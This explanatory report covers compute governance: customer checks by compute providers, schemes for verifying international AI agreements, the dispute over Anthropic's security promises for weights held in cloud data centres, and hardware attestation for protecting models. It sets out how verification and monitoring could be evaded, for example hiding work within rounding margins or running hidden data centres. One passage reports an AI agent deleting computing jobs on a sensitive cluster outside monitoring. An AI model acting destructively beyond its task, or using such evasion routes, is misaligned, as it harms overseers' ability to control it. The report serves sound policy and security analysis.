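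A customer's owners can be hard to identify. The provider can ask for a list of shareholders, look up each corporate shareholder in a company register, and repeat the step until it reaches a person or a listed company. But many registers don't publish the real owners, and a nominee can hold shares for someone else. The location of a company's headquarters can also be unclear. In articles published on 16 November, Johnson describes Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, as a Chinese company, while Stan describes it as a Singapore company.

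### What the provider sees and what it takes on trust

Compute providers commonly rely on four contract tools. The table assumes a provider that rents out whole machines and does not look inside them.

| Tool | What the provider can observe | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Company papers, source of payments, log-in addresses | Who ultimately owns the customer, and whether it is renting for somebody else |
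| Declared end use | Number of chips, hours of use, power draw, volume of network traffic | The purpose of the work |
| Acceptable-use terms | Complaints from outsiders, connections to suspicious addresses | The content of the workload |
| Termination right | When the customer loses access, how much data it has copied out | What was in the copied data |

Suppose a contract contains this invented clause: "Customer warrants that its ultimate parent is not headquartered in a restricted country, that it will not resell access, and that it will use the service only for recommendation systems." The provider can investigate the parent company before signing. It can also look for signs of resale, such as log-ins from many unrelated companies, but a careful reseller could route them all through one address.

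The promise about recommendation systems is the hardest to check. Power use and traffic can help separate training from serving, because a large training run usually keeps all its chips busy for weeks, with short dips when it saves its progress, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily activity. But these patterns are poor evidence of what a customer is training. A shopping company could truthfully declare a recommendation system and also train a language model on the same chips at night.

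Providers could learn more by reading the customer's files or memory, but few customers would accept that, since their models and data are often their most valuable secrets. Confidential computing keeps software and data inside TEEs while they are in use. If it works as intended, the provider cannot read them, which protects an honest developer's secrets but also hides a forbidden workload.

Acceptable-use terms work best when a breach harms someone who can report it. If a customer uses rented chips to attack a bank, the bank can trace the traffic and complain to the provider. But no outsider notices a prohibited training run, so the provider may not hear about it until the customer releases the model, if that ever happens.

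Termination is the strongest of the four because it does not depend on a court. A compute provider can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a chip seller cannot recall a chip from Shenzhen. But a customer who loses access two months into a three-month training run can take the latest saved copy of its model and finish training elsewhere.

If a customer makes a false statement, the provider can sue for breach of warranty, but a shell company may have no money to pay damages. The provider could also lose its own access to new chips, and no liability cap in the customer's contract would limit that loss. A provider with a long-term business therefore has good reason to check, while one that expects to close after a single lucrative deal has much less to lose. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 760 chips pays about $13 million a year, so even a $50,000 investigation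 of the customer's ownership would cost less than 0.4% of the first year's revenue.

The US government has made customer checks a condition of sale before. Under a January 2026 rule, exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 qualify for case-by-case review only if the exporter certifies, among other things, customer checks and safeguards against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The warning signs for cloud companies in BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* included helping certain foreign-headquartered customers train advanced models. BIS never enforced that rule and has now rescinded most of it.

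All these measures use the customer's nationality as a crude proxy for what it does with the chips. They burden a Chinese company whose plans are harmless and let through a dangerous project by a company from anywhere else. Mauricio Baker and four co-authors argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some country-wide bans and let American companies sell more without giving up the bans' security aims.

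### Checking the work without reading it

Such a check would have to show that a workload followed a rule while keeping the model, data and code secret. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts:

- confirm that the operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says;
- test whether the declared models, data and code have the required properties;
- account for all the computing done in known data centres;
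- make sure that nobody is running a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

Re-running samples addresses the declared work. In outline it could go like this:

1. During training the operator regularly saves the state of the model, called a checkpoint. It gives the verifier a cryptographic commitment to each checkpoint, and to the code and data.
2. After training, the verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
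3. A small group of computers that both sides guard loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval and repeats the training up to the next one.
4. The computers compare the result with the operator's next checkpoint and report only whether the two match.

The commitments stop the operator from inventing a history after it learns which intervals the verifier has picked. As with testing servers in a warehouse, if the operator misreported 1% of the intervals, 300 random samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a run with 10,000 intervals, checking 300 means repeating 3% of the training.

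A match is hard to define because AI chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time. This changes the rounding, so an honest re-run may not reproduce the checkpoint exactly. The verifier has to allow some difference, and a cheat may be able to hide within that margin. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run while concealing something else.

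Re-running declared work can't detect work the operator left out, but power meters can help. In another example with invented numbers, a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million available chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares 6.5 million chip-hours of work and 0.7 million idle, but the meters suggest that only 0.2 million were idle. The operator would then have left out 0.5 million chip-hours of work, enough to run almost 700 chips all month.

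The missing hours are about 7% of the total. If the verifier's estimate of how much power the declared work should use is off by a similar amount, that error could explain the discrepancy. Someone could also cheat by declaring an inefficient program, secretly running an efficient one, and using the time saved for something else. Verifiers therefore need good models of how fast each kind of workload should run and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list building these models among the open research problems.

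### Six layers, some of them ready

Baker and colleagues combine these and other methods into six layers of verification. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and limited the scheme to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Each layer, once fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own, so that if one misses a violation, the others can still detect it.

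| Layer | What it would use | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records of what the chip ran | Secure boot (a check on software at start-up) and confidential computing, in some versions | A way to identify disguised workloads, and hardware that rivals can trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Possibly some suitable devices | Taps that both sides have vetted, and software to interpret the traffic |
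| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, with re-runs of declared work | Power meters | Accurate models of workloads, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Precedents in other fields | Evidence of how well they would work |
| Interviews | Staff's answers to inspectors | Precedents in other fields | A reliable way to detect lies |
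| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Intelligence agencies | Findings that third parties can check |

The three layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but the three technical ones could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a country that distrusts the chip's designer has little reason to trust those features. It may also have to replace insecure chips it already owns. External devices avoid part of this problem because both sides can examine them, and engineers could fit some to existing chips.

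FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", is an ambitious proposal to put a second processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. This processor would check the data entering and leaving the chip against an agreed rule and sign a statement about the result. It might certify, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations. The design is flexible because the parties could change the rule later by updating the software.

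Baker and colleagues put flexHEGs in the same category as network taps and expect the strongest taps to need redesigned hardware around the chip. Designing, manufacturing and trying to break that hardware would take years, and replacing existing machines would take years more. A simple tap fitted to today's servers could be ready sooner, but it would capture less information and be easier to bypass.

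A flexHEG could block work that breaks the rule as well as report it. Whoever controls the updates to such a device could then switch off another country's AI, which critics of American location checks already fear. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent one government from using the device as a weapon, but it would also slow the response to a real violation.

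The human layers work better when more people know about a violation. If 200 employees know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. At the same rate, a secret project with ten trusted staff has only about a 10% chance of exposure. Even the 87% figure may be too optimistic, because a government that threatens whistleblowers' families makes every employee less willing to report, so their chances are not independent.

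### Promises between states

Commercial parties can accept weaker evidence than states can, because a court can make the loser of a dispute pay. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between two countries only if both accept its jurisdiction, and it relies on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, to enforce its judgments. If either country broke a promise to limit its AI training, no court could compel it to stop or to compensate the other. Money would also be a poor remedy if the breach had produced a decisive military advantage.

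Damages do not apply here, so the earlier condition for deterrence depends only on the threat that the other side will respond, for example by leaving the agreement or imposing sanctions. The other side can respond only to a breach it detects. A state that keeps its promise while its rival secretly trains a larger model may also end up weaker than if there had been no agreement, so it has reason to refuse to sign unless it expects to catch cheating early.

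A treaty can strengthen this evidence by specifying in advance how to interpret a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where others can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate with inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise make it a violation to block an inspection or disconnect a sensor, so inspectors would not need to prove what happened while the sensor was off.

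Even perfect verification would show only that both states kept to the agreed technical rule, not that the rule made their models safe.

### Secrecy, cost and hidden data centres

Governments and companies may refuse these checks for fear of espionage. A network tap carries the traffic of a model worth billions of dollars, so a compromised tap would be very useful for spying. The usual proposal is to process the readings on site, in computers that both sides guard, and release only the verdict. This is sound in principle, but it moves the risk to the guarded computers, which intelligence agencies would target. Power meters reveal less than taps and might be acceptable sooner. Baker and colleagues concede that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power, which is one reason they confine it to very large uses of computing.

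The same limit keeps the cost down, since it leaves out universities, small companies and anyone else with only a few hundred chips. A developer that can pay for a training run can afford to repeat 3% of it. Replacing hundreds of thousands of insecure chips would cost far more, so adding sensors and taps to existing machines looks like the better investment, even if their evidence is weaker.

Undeclared data centres are the most serious difficulty, because meters and taps cannot monitor a site that nobody knows about. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would be hard to conceal from satellites and foreign intelligence. A site with 10,000 would draw 14 megawatts and could pass for a factory. Spreading the chips across several buildings would make them even harder to find, but would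 slow training.

Records of chip sales are too incomplete to narrow the search reliably. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is even roughly right, China already contains enough untracked chips for dozens of sites of the smaller size. An agreement that began today would have to rely on informants and intelligence agencies to find such sites. It would be safer if its limits were high enough that 10,000 hidden chips could not upset the balance.

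## Model weights in other companies' data centres: the dispute over Anthropic's security policy

Just as a compute provider has to trust what its customer says about the work, the customer has to trust the provider with the model. Anthropic sells access to Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies of the weights are stored in other companies' data centres. In 2025 this led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic was keeping a written promise about security.

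### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under level 3, or ASL-3.

At that level, under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It specified which attackers it meant:

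- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

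A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, meaning those who have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

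Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria in a partner company's data centre, even if the partner had different safeguards.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, sent his concerns to Anthropic privately and published them a month or two later. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues as follows:

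1. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Those companies offer Claude in many regions, so the weights are probably on ordinary servers in many of their data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team physical access to such a server. Staff could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
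4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against these teams, and is probably violating its policy.

The second step is a reasonable inference from public product pages. The third is conjecture about how three large companies run their data centres. For the fourth, Habryka relied on the long history of attacks on hardware and on an Anthropic paper setting out the measures confidential computing would need to protect a model from its host. He wrote that most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

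Another participant in the discussion disputed the fourth step, citing Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon designed Nitro so that no employee can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that an attacker who can take the hardware apart has options that a logged-in employee does not. The review is evidence that Nitro would stop a curious or bribed administrator, but weaker evidence that it would stop a team with a laboratory and its employer's permission.

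Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker and then put its model weights in data centres belonging to companies in that class. He did not consider the choice especially reckless, and he did not expect a theft soon. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

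### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply was clear and came from someone in a position to know, but it included no evidence that readers could check.

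Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic and later led the policy's rewrite, gave a different answer. He said the May 2025 change had put the threat out of scope. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI is anywhere near its current abilities. His main worry was terrorists, alone or in small groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic thieves was enough to guard against them.

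The two replies are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere and still exclude certain people from it. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote to him that the May change dealt with the concern. The dispute was then about whether an executive or technician at Amazon is an "insider" at Anthropic.

### Who counts as an insider

The footnote gives some support to Karnofsky's reading, since it defines the sophisticated insider by access to systems and does not mention who employs the person. He also pointed to the definition used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Security practitioners commonly treat anyone with authorised access as a potential insider, because employees and contractors with such access are hard to defend against for the same reasons.

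The rest of the document fits Habryka's reading better. The footnote explains the phrase "internal employees". In the changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft, which seems unlikely to refer to the staff of three cloud companies. The clause on partners' environments would achieve little if the policy excluded everyone at the partner who could reach the machines. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100.

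Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which a technician who can open a server has even without authorisation to see what is on it. Karnofsky later said that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded as it was. He considered partner staff who could touch the machines but lacked that authorisation to be in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he was not familiar with all the details and the decision was not his.

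This concession matters more than the argument about definitions because it means the promise covers most of the attackers Habryka described after all. Whether Anthropic kept the promise therefore depends on whether its controls would stop them. Habryka thought the controls would probably fail, but neither man offered evidence that could settle the question.

Another possible defence was that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which employ some of the best security researchers in the world, could plausibly take three of the ten places on the list of excluded non-state groups. Habryka rejected this because a theft by the host would need no new zero-day attack, and because a list that included them would be hard to keep to ten. His first point slightly misreads the exclusion, which depends on a group's capabilities and not on the method it would use. But Anthropic's stated reason for excluding those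 groups was that a stolen model would not much increase their ability to do harm, and it never named the cloud companies among them.

If the promise had been a warranty in a contract, a court could have decided what "insider" meant, and many courts interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. The RSP has no counterparty, and under the current version an Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgement calls on interpretation. Some laws now penalise a developer that misstates its safety policy, but a regulator would first have to establish what the policy promised.

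### What protects the weights from their host

An outsider can check where Claude is on sale, how Anthropic has changed its policy, and which security certificates a cloud company holds, but not who has entered a server room or where in the building the weights exist in readable form. The table sorts the barriers between the cloud company's staff and the weights by the assurance they offer to someone outside both companies.

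| Barrier | What it does | Evidence or promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Makes a stolen disk or intercepted traffic useless. An ordinary server still has to decrypt the weights to run the model. | Promise, unless the chip can attest to its protections |
| Access controls | Limit who can reach the weights and how fast data can leave | Promise, though an auditor with access could test them |
| Logs | Record log-ins, transfers and visits | Promise to the public. Evidence for Anthropic, if it can trust whoever keeps them |
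| Security certifications | Show that independent auditors examined a company's controls | Evidence, limited to what the auditors examined |
| Contract terms | Oblige the provider to maintain security and accept audits | Promise |
| Threat of prosecution | Makes theft costly for those who are caught | Neither. It is a reason to expect good behaviour |

Anthropic has published the most detail about access controls. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable measures for protecting weights. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects requests from unapproved network locations, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

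Another measure limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Anthropic describes the weights of its models as running to several terabytes. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 megabits per second (both numbers are invented):

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / 10⁸ bits per second = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

At 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer would take 27 minutes. The limit gives the security team almost two days to notice an unusual transfer. But it only slows theft over the network, not theft by someone who copies the weights to a disk inside the building and carries it out.

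The same is true of much of the list. It is well suited to stopping remote hackers and careless employees. Physical attacks are one of the six kinds of threat that Anthropic says it considers, yet none of the ten measures concerns physical access to servers. The list covers only notable controls, so Anthropic may well have others. The cloud company's own software also enforces some of the ten, which is a problem if the cloud company is the suspect.

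Logs have a similar weakness, because they contain only the events that the system recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes an example at Anthropic, where an AI agent working for an employee deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone, and the company could not confirm its belief that the agent had made an honest mistake. A copied file is harder to notice than a deleted one, because the original is still there.

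Certifications are the only barrier in the table that gives the public evidence from a third party. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, independent accountants test over a period of months whether a company's security controls worked as described. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic states that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. These requirements combine a contractual promise with outside checks, and they should expose a careless provider. They do much less against Habryka's scenario, in which management orders the theft, because auditors test the controls that management has set up.

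Prosecution is probably the strongest barrier to a cloud company stealing model weights. The earlier condition for deterrence applies here without a liability cap, because a contract cannot limit criminal penalties or the loss of other customers. Suppose the stolen weights would be worth $10 billion to a rival cloud company, and discovery would cost the company $200 billion in fines, lost business and market value. The theft then makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. If 20 people have to know about the theft and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, and the executives would also risk prison.

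Habryka answered this kind of reasoning with the example of Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests for years although the company had a great deal to lose. The example shows that large firms sometimes take such risks, but not that they do so often, and his own 6% estimate suggests he did not think they did.

### Security levels in the rewritten policy

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that the company had kept its existing ASL-3 protections but weakened its commitments to stronger security in the future. Those commitments are now mostly recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone, arguing that a company that slowed down to meet them would fall behind less careful rivals.

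The recommendations use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, whose 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels (SL):

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who take easy opportunities.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime groups and reduce the risk from insiders.
- SL4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5 should stop even those agencies' top-priority operations.

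Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Karnofsky maintains that no one can currently achieve SL5.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no clause about third-party data centres and also drops the list of attackers in scope. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it describes in Risk Reports every three to six months. It also promises to keep its practices in line with those descriptions or report noteworthy changes. So if security at a partner's data centre fell below the description, Anthropic could still comply by disclosing it, though it also says it should try to prevent lasting changes that significantly raise the risk.

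The question of insiders now falls under the Risk Reports and remains unresolved. In February, Anthropic again put corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope. It defined these insiders by the same kind of access as before, but the definition no longer depends on the phrase "internal employees", which makes Karnofsky's original reading easier to defend than it was in 2025. Habryka had proposed three remedies: openly exempt the major compute providers, use a different word, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification. Anthropic adopted none of Habryka's remedies in the report's security appendix or in version 3.4.

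By August the company was more open about the limits of its security. According to ai.rud.is's account of that month's Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks, and says that no other leading developer can either. It expects the problem to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity. The report repeats the ten measures but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. It is sensible to keep a list of weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions also prevent the public from knowing whether any of the caveats concern other companies' data centres.

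Under version 3.4, outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for a review. The reviewers then see nearly everything. They could tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view of the risk, without revealing what was redacted.

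Google DeepMind's published position is more specific in that it names security levels. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended a minimum RAND level for the whole field for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for help with weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for fully automating AI research. An auditor can test a company against a named level more easily than against "most attackers". But these levels are only recommendations, and outsiders can check what security Google has achieved no better than they can check Anthropic's claims. Google does have the advantage of running its Gemini models largely in its own data centres, so fewer of the people near the machines work for other companies.

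### Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to run Claude in Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, which also develops a rival model. Google, another competitor, had long hosted Claude. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have a huge number of other cloud customers, many of which would leave if their provider stole from one of them. SpaceX has a much smaller cloud business to lose, so this deterrent protects Anthropic less there.

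For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic itself advises developers to defend against the strongest plausible attacker that is not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats, but no such regime exists yet. By this reasoning, developers should treat a competitor that owns the data centre they use as a possible thief of their model weights.

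Two kinds of contract term would matter most for safety in a deal like this. One is a right for the host to take back its capacity. A host that could do so at short notice would have power over a competitor's service, and the contract would need to settle who erases the machines before they change hands. The other is a right for Anthropic to station its own guards or sensors at the site, which would give it evidence independent of the host. A bare promise by the host not to look at the weights would add little, since stealing trade secrets is already illegal.

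The policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The third party could confirm that the officer reviewed a hosting contract, but its review does not cover whether the officer was right to approve the contract. Anthropic may also redact a Risk Report to meet contractual obligations to other companies, so a confidentiality clause in a hosting contract could keep the relevant facts from the public.

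### Failures at suppliers

Two access-control failures described in the August Risk Report involved smaller suppliers, not a data centre's owner. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The contractors could use it for about two weeks but did not get its weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

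In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral announced that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports differing accounts from the two companies. Cathedral said its agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

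The two incidents are good evidence that safeguards at Anthropic's suppliers can fail without Anthropic noticing, for about two weeks in one case and eleven months in the other. They are weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because the vendors' workers were using the models and had no copies of the weights.

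## How hardware attestation protects model weights, and where it stops

The owner of an ordinary server can read any model that runs on it, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and hardware attestation lets the model's developer check that the protection is on before handing over the decryption key.

Nvidia has published a reference design for protecting model weights on a customer's own machines, last updated in June 2026. Suppose a bank wants to run a proprietary model on confidential documents that it won't send to the developer, and the developer won't share the weights. Nvidia says its design lets the bank run the model without being able to read it, and without the developer ever seeing the documents.

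### From an encrypted file to a working model

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a complete operating system. Besides the developer and the bank, the design needs a verifier, which checks the chips' reports, and a key store, which holds the decryption key. In the example Nvidia tested, the security company Fortanix supplies both. The sequence in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* is roughly this:

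1. The developer builds a disk image containing an operating system, the software that runs the model and little else. It puts the fingerprints of this software on an approved list, encrypts the weights, and gives the key store the key and the conditions for its release.
2. The bank receives the image and the encrypted weights, and starts the virtual machine with the processor and GPUs in protected mode.
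3. As the machine starts, it measures its firmware and software, which means computing a fingerprint of each component.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, as in a location ping, and the virtual machine returns signed reports from the processor and the GPUs that are tied to it.
5. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the measurements against the approved list.
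6. If everything matches, the key store sends the key over a secure channel that ends inside the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

A machine can record a long start-up in one short value by chaining the fingerprints:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next component)

A change to any component changes every value after it, and software that loads later cannot restore the expected result. Under the tests in Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, even a different number of virtual processors should block the key. A legitimate update also blocks the key until someone records and approves the new measurements, as Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires, so urgent security patches take longer to install.

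Nvidia calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable", which is a fair description for some terms. If the bank only warranted that it would run the model in approved software, the developer would have to discover a breach and sue. With attestation, a bank that changes the software doesn't get the key. The developer can also disable the key when a licence ends, and the model will not start again. But the mechanism can enforce only conditions that the verifier can check, so the developer must still rely on the contract for terms such as a promise not to use the model's answers for fraud.

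### What a valid report proves

If the signing keys are still secret, a valid report proves that a genuine chip produced it, that the chip's protections were on, and that the machine loaded the named software at launch. This is enough to stop a bank administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying the weights from a disk or attaching a debugging tool.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists what the design does not protect against. The table gives an example of each exclusion, and the last row adds a claim about the model itself.

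| What the report does not prove | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The approved software has no flaws. | A bug lets an outsider extract the weights. |
| The software's author is honest. | The developer's image secretly copies the bank's documents. |
| The application does not log private data. | It saves every question in a file that support staff can read. |
| The people who control the key are honest. | An administrator approves software that leaks the weights. |
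| Nothing leaks indirectly. | Someone infers a secret from the timing of the machine's work. |
| Nobody has attacked the hardware. | Someone with access to the server has stolen its signing key. |
| The service will keep running. | The bank switches the machine off. |
| The model is safe. | The approved software runs a dangerous model exactly as intended. |

Another limit is that the attestation report describes the virtual machine at launch. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a virtual machine can receive more memory after it starts, and that the report does not cover the contents of this memory. The usual solution is to approve only start-up software that checks each later component before running it. Requesting new reports while the machine runs would also help, and MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation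 Framework* (2026) is a public draft on how to do so.

A report on the software also does not necessarily identify the model, because the same program can load many different models. A customer who wants to know which one is answering needs a further link between the report and a particular file of weights. Attested evaluations, which a later section covers, depend on that link.

### Who checks the software and who controls the key

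A matching fingerprint shows that the machine loaded the approved software, but someone still has to find out what that software does. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, recommends letting every party audit the source code. This is possible because the code contains no secrets, and the weights and users' data arrive later, encrypted.

Auditing the source code is not enough if one party then builds the program alone. The developer could add a function that copies the bank's documents, or the bank could add one that copies the weights. The paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, which produces an identical file every time. One party publishes the finished program, and the others build it themselves and compare the results.

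Nvidia's design is less strict. The developer builds the image, and the parties agree on signed files and measurements without necessarily seeing each other's source code. Nvidia accepts that customers with sensitive data may still want a source review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build. A bank that asks for none of these has good evidence that the machine is running the developer's image, but must rely on the developer's word that the image is harmless.

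The key store can undo all this work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the key can, in effect, decrypt the model. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could change the rules and obtain the key without ever touching the TEE. The paper compares three places to put the store:

- **With the cloud company that hosts the model.** This is the most convenient option, but the cloud company could bypass the rules and use the key.
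- **On a machine that the developer owns.** The host then has no control over the key, but the developer has to build a secure store and connect it to the host over an outside network.
- **Inside the TEE.** The key never leaves protected memory. This is the hardest to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own.

In Nvidia's sequence, the developer uploads the key to an on-premises store. If the customer controls that store and only software rules protect it, the arrangement fails Pattern Labs and Anthropic's test, because the customer could technically decrypt the weights. Nvidia's documents also allow for a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys, which would be safer. A developer should find out which kind of store the customer has before uploading anything.

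The approved list also needs to be kept up to date. If an old software version with a security flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise withdrawing access from retired versions and logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key store offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

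### The cost in speed

Developers and customers are more likely to accept these procedures if protected machines run almost as fast as ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026) tested this on a server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without the protections, using the same disks and GPUs.

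| Work | Model | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Answering, software that does not overlap its steps | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 2–3% |
| Long answers, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | About 3% |
| Long answers, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 1.5% |
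| Short answers, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 14% |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | A 41-billion-parameter model | 8 | 13% |
| Training, mostly 8-bit numbers | The same model | 8 | 24% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network at a time | A model with about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% |

Slowdown is measured as the loss in output per second when a model is answering requests, and as the extra time per step when it is being trained. The MiniMax tests used 32 simultaneous requests with prompts of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Long answers had 2,048 tokens and short ones 256.

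The worst slowdown in generating answers comes mainly from software. Normally, a GPU starts on the next token while it sends the previous one to the CPU. With the protections on, standard software waits for the transfer to finish before starting the next token, but a patch removes this wait.

Each command from the processor to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer, because it travels over an encrypted channel. In a test with the model Qwen3.5-9B, the processor sent about 185 commands per step:

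185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

This is close to the measured increase, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording the commands in advance and sending them as a batch.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it slows those links by 10% to 18%. Training slows down the most because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Short answers are also affected because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

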